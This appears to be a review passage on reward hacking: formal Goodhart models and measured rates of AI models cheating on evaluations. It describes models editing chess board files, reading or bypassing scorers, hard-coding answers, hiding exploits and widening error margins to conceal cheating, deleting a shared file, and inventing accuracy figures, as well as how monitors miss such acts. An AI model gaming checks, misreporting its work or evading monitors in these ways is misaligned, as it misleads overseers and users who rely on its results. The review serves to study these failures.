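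They illustrate the model with a service that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the service starts with these two at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, a total of 18. As the optimiser shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total can rise towards its maximum of 20, where all four equal 5. But the proxy keeps improving past that point. It peaks when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero, which brings the total down to 14.1.

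Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved a more alarming result, that optimisation can push overall value below any level if some omitted attribute can fall far enough and a condition called compactness holds. Roughly, compactness means that, whatever standard one sets, a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or leaves the world below that standard.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the attribute the proxy omits may have a floor. In Neth's example, people value happiness and beauty equally and the proxy counts only happiness. Whether they start with 2 of each or 3 of each, full optimisation leaves them with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, which is slightly better overall than the first starting point but worse than the second. A hard constraint could supply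 such a floor, if designers knew which attribute needed one. Compactness is too strong because it excludes any measure of value that has a lowest point, although a proxy can do damage even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth replaces it with a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some attribute the proxy omits is above its minimum today and every achievable world in which it falls to that minimum is worse than the present one. A university department that maximises its number of publications might meet this condition, because no number of worthless papers would make up for its research losing all significance. Under Actual Balance, maximising the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than if they had done nothing. But this conclusion follows largely from the condition itself, which amounts to assuming that the proxy omits something indispensable. Whether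 a given proxy does so is an empirical question that the theorem cannot settle. Neth also stresses that the result concerns only the long run, and it gives no estimate of how soon the decline begins.

In the same model, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the harm disappears if the AI must hold every omitted attribute constant, because each gain in the proxy is then a real gain. Neth replies that people often omit an attribute because they cannot measure it, which also makes it hard to hold constant.

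### When the evaluator checks only part of the work

Economists have long known that people paid for measurable results tend to neglect the rest of their job. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply that theory to AI. They assume that the quality of work has several dimensions, that an evaluator covers only some of them, that the agent responds to evaluation, and that its effort is limited. The agent's weight on each dimension combines the evaluator's reward r with the dimension's true importance w:

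- Measured: λr + (1 − λ)w
- Unmeasured: (1 − λ)w

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the score, rather than the goal itself, drives the agent's behaviour. Whenever λ is above zero, the agent puts less effort than it should into unmeasured dimensions. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug".

How much this matters depends on λ. Suppose a coding agent divides its effort between passing tests, which the evaluator measures, and writing readable code, which it does not. The two matter equally, r and w are both 1, and quality grows with the square root of effort. The ideal split is even. At λ = 0.5 the agent puts 80 per cent of its effort into the tests, and total quality is 5 per cent below the ideal. At λ = 0.9 it puts 99 per cent into the tests, and quality is 23 per cent below the ideal. Some distortion is unavoidable in the model,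 but training that lowers λ reduces it. "Reward hacking" here covers ordinary neglect, which is much milder than tampering with the tests.

A fifth assumption concerns tools. Each pair of tools that an agent can combine may add a new way for its work to go wrong, and 100 tools make 4,950 pairs. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of dimensions that evaluators cover falls towards zero. Wang and Huang claim that hacking therefore grows without bound, but this does not follow, because their first theorem does not establish that distortion always increases as coverage shrinks. If the same agent, at λ = 0.5, faces 100 equally important dimensions and the evaluator measures one, the loss is about 0.5 per cent, a tenth of what it was when the evaluator measured one of two dimensions. The unmeasured dimensions compete for effort mostly with each other,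 and the agent divides its effort among them just as it would if it were pursuing the true goal.

The result also does not hold if the evaluation covers every dimension. Wang and Huang think this is possible in formal verification, where a mathematical proof covers everything in the specification, but unrealistic for general AI. They also conjecture that, above some level of ability, an agent gains more by making its work hard to evaluate than by doing it better.

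### Choosing the best of n

The earlier model of a safety test, in which a score is true safety plus luck, can also show exactly what happens as optimisation pressure increases. A developer generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Each answer's score is its real value plus an error. The value and the error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

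As with the safety test, half of any score is real value on average. If m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, the winning answer's score averages √2 × m and its real value averages half that, m/√2. For 100 answers, m is about 2.51, so the real value is about 1.8. For 1,000 answers, m is about 3.24 and the real value is about 2.3. The real value keeps rising as n grows, though more and more slowly.

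The score misranks many pairs of answers, so it is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' standard, yet more selection always helps. This is a counterexample to the idea that enough optimisation of any imperfect proxy must defeat the proxy's purpose.

If the error instead follows a Cauchy distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has far heavier tails, it exceeds 10 about once in 32 draws. Under a normal distribution, this practically never happens.

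| Answers (n) | Real value of the winner, normal error | Real value of the winner, Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.006 |

If the error in the scores is normally distributed, a very high score usually takes both real value and luck. If the error follows a Cauchy distribution, very high scores come mostly from enormous errors, and the answers with those errors are no better than average. Choosing the top scorer from more than a handful of answers then loses the gain that selection made among the first few.

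Even so, the real value only falls back towards zero, the average for an answer picked at random. It cannot fall below that while value and error are independent, because a better answer always has a better chance of being selected. Selection does worse than picking at random only if the answers with the most inflated scores also tend to be bad. This sometimes happens, as in the complaints example, where deleting complaints unread earned the top score because it skipped the work.

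Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found the same division in language model training. Developers often penalise KL divergence, which measures how far the model's behaviour has moved from the original model's. If the reward's error is light-tailed, relaxing the penalty lets the best policies reach any level of real value. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the original model.

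Suppose one absurd answer is scored a million points too high, and the original model gives that answer once in a trillion times. A new policy gives it once in a thousand times and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by about 1,000 points, but its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.02, because 999 answers in 1,000 stay the same. Picking the best of 1,000 answers can produce a divergence of up to 5.9, according to a bound quoted in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, yet this larger change is an improvement if the errors are normally distributed. Distance from the original model is therefore a poor guide to danger unless one also knows something about the errors.

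Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They warn, however, that heavy tails are common in the real world and that future sources of reward may have them. The "catastrophe" in their title means only that the reward becomes very high while the model becomes no more useful than before training.

### When to stop optimising

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked at how often extra optimisation does harm. They generated small artificial environments, such as grids for an agent to cross, with random pairs of true rewards and proxies, and increased the optimisation pressure step by step. The true reward dropped from an earlier peak in only 19.3 per cent of the experiments, although nearly all of the pairs would count as hackable. The percentage is weak evidence about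 real AI systems, whose rewards are not random, but it does show that optimising a hackable proxy need not lower the true reward.

The explanation uses the same picture of rewards as arrows. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. An optimiser starts inside the solid and moves along the proxy's arrow. If the true reward's arrow is less than 90 degrees away, the true reward rises too. When the optimiser reaches a face, it has to turn and slide along it in whatever direction still raises the proxy, and that direction may lower the true reward. The same can happen at each new face, while the proxy rises less with each step.

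This suggests a rule for when to stop optimising. Suppose the designers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. They should stop once the proxy's gain, per unit of change in behaviour, drops below sin θ times the largest gain possible. If θ is 30 degrees, that means stopping when progress falls to half the maximum rate. Karwowski and colleagues proved that the rule avoids the decline, and it did so in all their experiments. But stopping early lost, on average, between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule also needs a correct value for θ. If the proxy is further from the goal than the designers believe, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule.

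### From a gap to a catastrophe

A score can be imperfect without being exploitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. This makes every score wrong but leaves their order unchanged, so optimising the proxy does no harm.

Even where there is a gap, the optimiser has to find a way to exploit it. Suppose the original model produces a particular exploit once in a million answers. Searching for the best of 1,000 answers has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it, while searching for the best of a million has a 63 per cent chance. Planning can shorten the search, but none of these theorems shows by how much.

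Whether optimising a proxy does harm also depends on what the result is compared with. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies* (2025), use a less demanding definition than Skalse and colleagues. They assume that the proxy correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, such as the model before further training. Reward hacking then means that optimising the proxy produces less true reward than the reference policy does. They also proved a limit on how much less, which depends on the strength of the correlation and on how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the reference policy's. Neth points out that such correlations are fragile. Publication counts may track good research while nobody is trying to raise them, but stop tracking it once optimisation removes everything the count omits.

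Defining hackability relative to a reference policy makes positive guarantees possible. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that a corrected proxy is unhackable if the only policies compared are the reference policy and the one that maximises the corrected proxy. That second policy may still fall well short of the ideal, but it cannot do worse than the reference policy.

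Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, make the fullest case that a gap between what developers want and what a trained system does can lead to disaster. They give two reasons why such a gap will exist. Training uses limited data, computing power and model size, so the system never fully achieves even the objective it was given. That objective also captures human preferences only roughly. They then draw on other researchers' theorems about tails, which resemble the best-of-n example. If the goal has heavier tails than the error, optimisation keeps helping. As the error's tails grow heavier, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful, and in the worst cases the expected value falls without limit. Since no one can write down the true goal, no one can measure those tails or predict when optimisation will start to do harm. They conclude that developers of general-purpose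 AI need a firm limit on optimisation.

Their first step is sound, and their call for a limit is reasonable if the stakes are high enough. Their claim that the harmful case is a "plausible default" is weak. The theorems behind it cover only particular families of distributions, and not knowing the shape of the tails does not make heavy tails likely. Maier and colleagues argue that errors can grow along the many dimensions a proxy leaves unconstrained, which is a reason for concern but does not show how likely harm is. The last step, from harmful optimisation to humans losing control, also assumes, without support from the mathematics of proxies, that capable agents will tend to protect themselves, gather resources and resist correction whatever their goals are.

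## How often do AI systems game their tasks?

Measured rates of gaming range from under 1 per cent of attempts to nearly 90 per cent, and both extremes come from the same model, OpenAI's o3. In a British government audit from July 2026, five leading models tried to cheat in 8 to 14 per cent of their runs. Much of the variation comes from the tests, because models cheat far more when a task is impossible or they can see the grader than they do on ordinary tasks.

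### From a boat race to language models

Researchers shared anecdotes about AI systems gaming their tasks long before anyone measured how often it happened. In the best-known example, from 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, using the game's score as its reward. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats. As Dharna and colleagues recount, circling earned about 20 per cent more points than human players scored, so the reward did not favour finishing the race.

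In 2018, Joel Lehman and colleagues published a collection of such stories from digital evolution, in which programs or robot designs mutate and the best performers survive. In one story, experimenters wanted to block mutations that made self-copying programs copy faster, so they tested each mutant on its own and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying sped up anyway, because the surviving programs had evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying until the test was over.

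Dharna and colleagues, who include Lehman, wrote *AI Finds A Way* as a sequel. Sixteen of its 26 anecdotes are new first-hand accounts. The anecdotes fall into five overlapping categories: superhuman play, flawed rewards, flawed environments, foundation models and scientific discovery. Foundation models are large models, such as the language models behind chatbots, that learn from huge amounts of internet data. The anecdotes about superhuman play and scientific discovery mostly describe successes rather than failures, such as a Go move that broke every convention and won the game.

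Unlike the boat-race agent, a language model has read enough to know what a race is for. Dharna and colleagues argue that this common sense has not ended exploits like the boat-race agent's and can make them worse. In one NetHack task, an agent had to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. Researchers rewarded it for whatever a language model judged to be progress, and it was scored as succeeding in 40 per cent of its attempts, which no earlier method had managed. But it had never left the first level. It had learned to eat a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which make monsters change their appearance at random. It then waited until one looked like the Oracle, and the scoring code accepted this. Earlier algorithms had not found the trick, and the researchers suspect that the language model's guidance made the search more powerful.

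Another anecdote in the collection suggests that skill at the intended task can also make an exploit pointless. An agent that had learned Minecraft from videos of human players found a glitch that put an item in its inventory without being crafted. The item was useless but still earned the reward. A version trained only on the opening minutes of human games, where players craft the basic tools properly, did not exploit the glitch. The researchers think this was because it was better at real crafting, which led to larger rewards later on.

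### Chess and coding tests

Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behaviour, had language models play Stockfish, a chess program they cannot beat, and told them to win. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that o3 hacked the game in 88 per cent of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board, and never won fairly. An earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview, attempted hacks in 36 per cent of 123 runs.

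These are among the highest rates on record, and they come from a single task that offered no honest way to succeed. In up to a quarter of cases, judges disagreed about whether a run was a hack. Two other OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini, attempted no hacks, but their runs unusually often failed for technical reasons, so they may not have got far enough to try.

On a broader set of tasks, o3 cheated much less. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, ran an early version of it on HCAST, a collection of software tasks, and on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 hacked in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST and about 30 per cent on RE-Bench, including every run on one problem. A small replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, also found hacks in all ten runs on one problem.

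In one of METR's examples, o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. Its code instead looked up the answer the scoring program had already worked out, returned it, and prevented the scorer from timing the work properly. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time, though on some other tasks it reliably answered that its hack was acceptable. Ignorance of what the user wants explains the boat-race agent's behaviour, but not a hack that the model itself describes as unwanted.

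People who attempted METR's tasks could earn more for higher scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in this way. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did so.

### Two results from the summer of 2026

A year later, cheating spoiled one of METR's main measurements. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model, to estimate its "50% time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that a model completes half the time. The test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

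| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts a 16-hour task ten times. It succeeds honestly in three runs, cheats in four and fails in three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the tester drops those runs, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50 per cent, so whether it is below, at or above 16 hours depends on the scoring rule.

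METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it tested with the same software, but did not publish the rate. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's account before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

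The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did publish rates. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of characters while following set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that goes outside the task's scope or breaks the rules. Common examples were searching the internet for the solution and attacking machines that were not the target. Attempts to cheat count even if they fail. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

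GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1 per cent. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the other rates as 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 per cent for GPT-5.5, 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each model had 475 runs. With that many independent runs, chance could shift each rate by two or three percentage points. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview is probably real, but the order of the three GPT models could easily be due to chance.

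Even at the lowest rate, 7.8 per cent of runs, a model has about a 56 per cent chance of trying to cheat at least once in ten runs, if the runs are independent. This supports the premise that a long enough search finds the gaps in a safety measure, although an attempt may fail.

The strong version of the exploitation hypothesis requires more than this, so it matters whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no clear relation between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. But it tested only five models from two companies, which is too few to rule out a trend. Even if more capable models don't try to cheat more often, the strong version could still be true if they succeed more often or do more damage when they succeed, as AISI warns they might.

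### Why one model can have several rates

Two other benchmarks help explain the spread. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems in folders where the agents could read and edit the tests. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* describes Hack-Verifiable TextArena, a set of 21 text-based games in which the researchers planted exploits for models to find.

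| Model | Test | Rate of gaming | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Chess against Stockfish | 88% | Ward |
| o3 | RE-Bench | About 30% | METR |
| o3 | Hack-Verifiable TextArena | 16% | *Hack-Verifiable Environments* |
| o3 | HCAST | 0.7% | METR |
| GPT-5 | EvilGenie, faulty tests | 44% (4 of 9) | Gabor and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | RE-Bench and HCAST together | 2.3% (18 of 789) | Gabor and colleagues, citing METR |
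| GPT-5 | EvilGenie, sound tests | 0.7% (1 of 145) | Gabor and colleagues |

Nine of the EvilGenie problems had tests that rejected some correct answers or contradicted the written problem. GPT-5 hacked four of those nine but only one of the 145 problems with sound tests. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 hacked three of the nine and 2 per cent of the sound problems, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro hacked two of the nine and under 1 per cent of the sound ones. Nine problems are too few for exact rates, but all three agents hacked a larger share of the faulty problems than of the sound ones.

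Models also tend to hack more when a possible task gets harder. In TextArena, the researchers made the word game Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle harder by adding disks, and most models hacked more as the difficulty rose. A likely reason is that an exploit only helps a model when it can't succeed honestly. The most alarming case in AISI's audit also came from an impossible task, which the institute had accidentally misconfigured. The model tried to get into AISI's systems by writing a program and running it on an outside internet service, which set off a security alert.

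Cheating is hard to track over time if models cheat mostly near the limit of their ability. As models improve, a fixed test will then show the rate falling, even if cheating has only moved to harder tasks. Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend across models of different dates, but they point out that their problems stayed the same while the models improved.

But an impossible task does not by itself lead to a high rate of cheating. When Zhong and colleagues altered tests to demand wrong answers, GPT-5 cheated on almost none of the problems in one programming set, and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated on about 5 per cent. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to hard-code an answer that is correct but rejected than one that is wrong. Some of the hacks on their faulty problems may therefore be fairly harmless.

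A visible scorer probably matters too. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the whole scoring program, which makes the scorer easier to bypass and, METR suspects, may also give the model the idea of bypassing it. But RE-Bench's tasks may also be harder than HCAST's, and METR ran them with different supporting software, so nobody knows how much of the 43-fold difference comes from seeing the scorer.

The definition of reward hacking can change its measured rate tenfold. Claude Sonnet 4 hard-coded answers in 2.1 per cent of the sound EvilGenie problems. In another 20.7 per cent it wrote what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions, such as a program that solves small cases and returns 0 for all large ones because 0 is usually right. They class these as undesirable but not as reward hacking. Counting them would raise the rate to nearly 23 per cent.

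Studies differ in what they count as gaming. METR counted some runs in which o3 tried to read an answer file that did not exist. TextArena counts a model that opens a hidden solution file, although the model's instructions never forbid opening files and it may only be exploring. At the other extreme, Ward reports that the AI company Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had broken into an outside organisation's systems. That figure cannot be compared with AISI's 14.1 per cent, because AISI counts acts as minor as a forbidden web search.

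The rates also have different denominators. In TextArena, a session of three games counts as hacked if the model exploits any one of them. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16 per cent of *successful* runs on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating. If a model succeeded in a quarter of its attempts, those runs would make up 4 per cent of all runs.

### How auditors catch a hack

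The easiest way to check for cheating is to ask the model. In AISI's audit, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Often they acknowledged the action but said the rules allowed it. AISI thinks some of these answers reflect real misunderstanding rather than lying, but an auditor who relied on them would miss much of the cheating.

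Auditors can also read the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. In METR's 2025 study, OpenAI ran METR's detector over 2,752 of o3's past answers. METR then read the suspicious cases and found reasoning about hacks that closely matched what the model did. AISI had less success a year later. When Claude Opus 4.7 cheated, it wrote no reasoning for the action in 87 per cent of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40 per cent, according to The Decoder. Opus 4.7 decides how much reasoning to write, so missing reasoning does not necessarily mean that it was hiding anything.

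METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is more optimistic, because it found that the best models in early 2026 had to write out long chains of reasoning to solve hard problems. The two findings are compatible, since a complicated plot might need pages of reasoning while looking up an answer online needs hardly any.

Gabor and colleagues compared ways of checking the work itself. They held back up to 30 per cent of each problem's tests, reasoning that a program with hard-coded answers would pass the tests the agent could see and fail the rest. On the sound problems, no hard-coded program passed every test, but three heuristic solutions did. Some legitimate programs failed a held-out test because they were slow or missed an unusual case. A few agents hard-coded answers and still failed the visible tests, so an auditor who examines only successful programs will miss some attempts. An automatic check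 for edited test files flagged Gemini for changing one, but also for deleting others after it had solved the problem, apparently to tidy up.

Their most accurate method was to have a second language model read each program. On sound problems, GPT-5 as judge raised one false alarm and missed no known hacks. These were short competition problems, and judging is harder on large software projects. Gabor and colleagues cite figures from METR, whose monitor missed 16.7 per cent of hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6 per cent of honest runs. Suppose 23 out of 1,000 runs are hacks, roughly the rate METR found for GPT-5. Such a monitor would catch about 19 hacks and flag about 45 honest runs, so most of its alarms would be false. This is why auditors usually have people review whatever a monitor flags.

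Researchers can avoid having to judge whether a model has gamed its task by planting exploits and recording their use. In TextArena, the software records whether a model reads the hidden solution, uses a deliberate bug in the game, or reads or edits its opponent's instructions. Twelve models did at least one of these in 17.2 per cent of sessions on average, with rates from 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. They used the deliberate bugs most, in about 35 per cent of sessions where one was available, and edited an opponent's instructions in under 4 per cent. In a separate experiment with ten Wordle games in a row, a model that had hacked once almost always did so again, so the hacking was probably not accidental. However, this method cannot detect exploits that the designers did not think of, which are the ones the hypothesis is mostly about.

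### Cheating that nobody counts

Collections of anecdotes can't show how often AI systems game their tasks, because they don't count the cases where a system did as it was told. Dharna and colleagues, for example, looked for surprising behaviour. Such collections can show that exploits turn up in many kinds of system, often when the researchers were studying something else. Dharna and colleagues strengthened this evidence by leaving out most staged tests of misbehaviour.

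Retelling can also make a case sound more striking than it was. In 2023, the press reported that GPT-4 had hired a worker online to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and pretended to be a person with poor eyesight. The model came up with the lie, but the researchers had suggested hiring someone and supplied the account, and one of them operated the website on the model's behalf.

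Audits count every run, so they can give a rate of cheating, but they test models under unusual conditions. AISI's models were told to hack something, and a model might treat the boundary between permitted and forbidden hacking as part of the puzzle. In a separate cybersecurity test, AISI gave models internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, which it says does not reflect how the public uses them. A rate of 14 per cent in such tests is weak evidence of how often a model cheats on everyday tasks such as tidying a spreadsheet.

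Concealment makes the measured rates too low. AISI calls its rates lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts. METR's 2025 study offers a rough way to estimate how many attempts go undetected. METR searched the same runs of an older Claude model twice, once by inspecting suspiciously high scores and once with an AI monitor. The first search found three hacks and the second found four, but two were the same, so there were five in all. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two such counts by multiplying them and dividing by the overlap. That gives 3 × 4 ÷ 2 = 6 hacks, or one that both searches missed. The numbers are tiny, and the formula assumes that a hack missed by one search is no more likely to be missed by the other. If a model hid a hack well, both searches would miss it, and the true total would be higher.

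Some agents try to hide what they have done. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, and documented 44 incidents. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes one in which an agent wrote an exploit that erased itself after running. In another, an agent that had accidentally seen the correct answer to a problem widened its stated margin of error so that its result would not look "implausibly tight". These examples include only attempts at concealment that failed. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

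METR is somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, reasoning that if OpenAI's monitoring caught so much cheating, it would probably have caught more dangerous tendencies too. That inference is reasonable if dangerous behaviour is about as easy to detect as cheating, but a model has more reason to hide a serious offence than a minor one. METR adds that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, because they could have learned to evade detection. A fall in the measured rate from 14 per cent to 2 per cent could therefore mean either that models cheat less or that they hide it better.

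An auditor can sometimes tell these apart by measuring something that the cheating affects but the test doesn't cover. The experimenters in Lehman's collection caught their programs playing dead during the test only because the programs kept copying themselves faster and faster outside it. For a coding agent, the equivalent is checking whether software that passed every test still works months later, when people are using it.

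## Can better training remove the tendency?

Better training can make gaming much rarer, but nobody has shown that it removes the tendency. In a December 2026 test, models' cheating rates ranged from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning, which makes models better at hard problems, can also teach them to pursue a grader's approval.

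The main rival to the exploitation hypothesis is that gaming comes from how developers train AI systems, not from optimisation itself. If so, social measures can work on a well-trained system, contrary to premise 4, and hard constraints become a backup rather than the foundation of safety.

### Wanting the rating or wanting the work

The rival view depends on the difference between an agent that looks for whatever its evaluator will rate highly and an agent that acts on values it has learned. In one thought experiment, a mother wants her son to take school seriously and can choose what he will care about. She could make him want to do whatever she would rate as hard work and good behaviour, or she could make him want to work hard and behave well.

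While the boy is young, both choices lead to much the same homework, but they lead to different behaviour as he gets cleverer. A boy who wants high ratings studies how his mother decides on them. Perhaps she has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly rates her son higher on days he spends near the gym, so he goes there more and studies less. With superhuman intelligence, he might find a meaningless scribble that makes her award ten million points instead of the usual eight or nine. A boy who wants to work hard might discover the same trick, but he would have no use for it, because scribbling isn't hard work.

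The evaluator could be a formula inside the agent's own planning rather than a separate person or program. Ratings become dangerous when the agent makes a high rating its whole aim and searches an enormous range of plans. Such a search selects for the rating's largest errors, as choosing the best of n answers did when the errors had heavy tails. Somebody who thinks of five ways to spend a Saturday and picks the most appealing is also using a rating, but they aren't trying to exploit its errors, and five options are unlikely to include one that the rating gets disastrously wrong.

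On this argument, a stricter evaluator does not solve the problem, because the agent has just as much reason to fool it. Simpler goals don't solve it either. An agent that searches widely enough for the top-rated way to plant flowers will find a plan that fools the evaluator and plants few flowers. Supporters conclude that the fault lies in the agent's design, not in the difficulty of writing down human values. They say developers should build agents that aim to do the task itself. Developers could still use scores in training, just as parents can use praise to raise a child whose main goal is not praise.

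This shows that a capable agent need not look for loopholes, but not that training will produce one that doesn't. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, an essay from Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, explains how training on scores can instead produce "fitness-seekers", AIs that aim to do well in training and tests. That aim is simple and works in every training task. In the story, both boys earn the same ratings when the mother judges correctly, but the boy who wants ratings earns more when she judges wrongly. A training process based only on ratings will therefore favour him.

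Redwood Research considers fitness-seekers safer in some ways than an AI with a long-term plan to take power. Many could be satisfied with few resources, each copy would care mainly about its own task, and they would probably misbehave early enough for people to notice. But Redwood still expects a vastly superhuman fitness-seeker to pose an enormous risk, because seizing control could become the most reliable way to get a good score.

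### Successive models on the same test

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It allows a fairer comparison than most because every model faces the same tasks. Its reward-hacking test puts agents through 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which they cheat. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

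| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the best- and worst-scoring models is much too wide to be chance. This is evidence against the idea that strong models game their tasks at a fixed rate whatever their developers do. Training is the most likely cause, but a stronger model may also score well partly because it can solve more of the tasks without cheating.

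Comparing successive models from one developer gives a better idea of what training can change. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. The fall is probably real, because Faisal's confidence interval for the newer model is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, but the older model's figure also has a margin of error. Google's rate fell from 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash to between 8.0 and 19.5 per cent for its Gemini 4 models. That comparison is looser because Flash is Google's name for its faster, cheaper models.

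These results can't be compared directly with those from other tests. METR found much more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than the 1.1 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol, but it set different tasks, so the difference does not show how far OpenAI's models improved.

An average over 25 scenarios can hide a serious weakness. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 per cent, almost exactly the figure for Claude Fable 5.2. Even at a rate of 0.8 per cent, a model has about a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent runs, and a company that runs thousands of agents a day would see cheating daily. Whether that matters depends on how bad the remaining cases are, which the average doesn't show.

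### What reinforcement learning adds

If training causes gaming, models that differ only in their training should game at different rates. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, came close to this comparison with two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1-Zero, which share an architecture and initial training data. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly to imitate good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. Thaman gave them multi-step tasks, such as searching server logs, that had both honest solutions and shortcuts. V3 exploited a shortcut in 0.6 per cent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent, with a similar gap in all four types of task.

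In one task, R1-Zero had to build a prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the checking program, noticed that the program never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. In its reasoning, it described this as a way to produce a valid submission in limited time.

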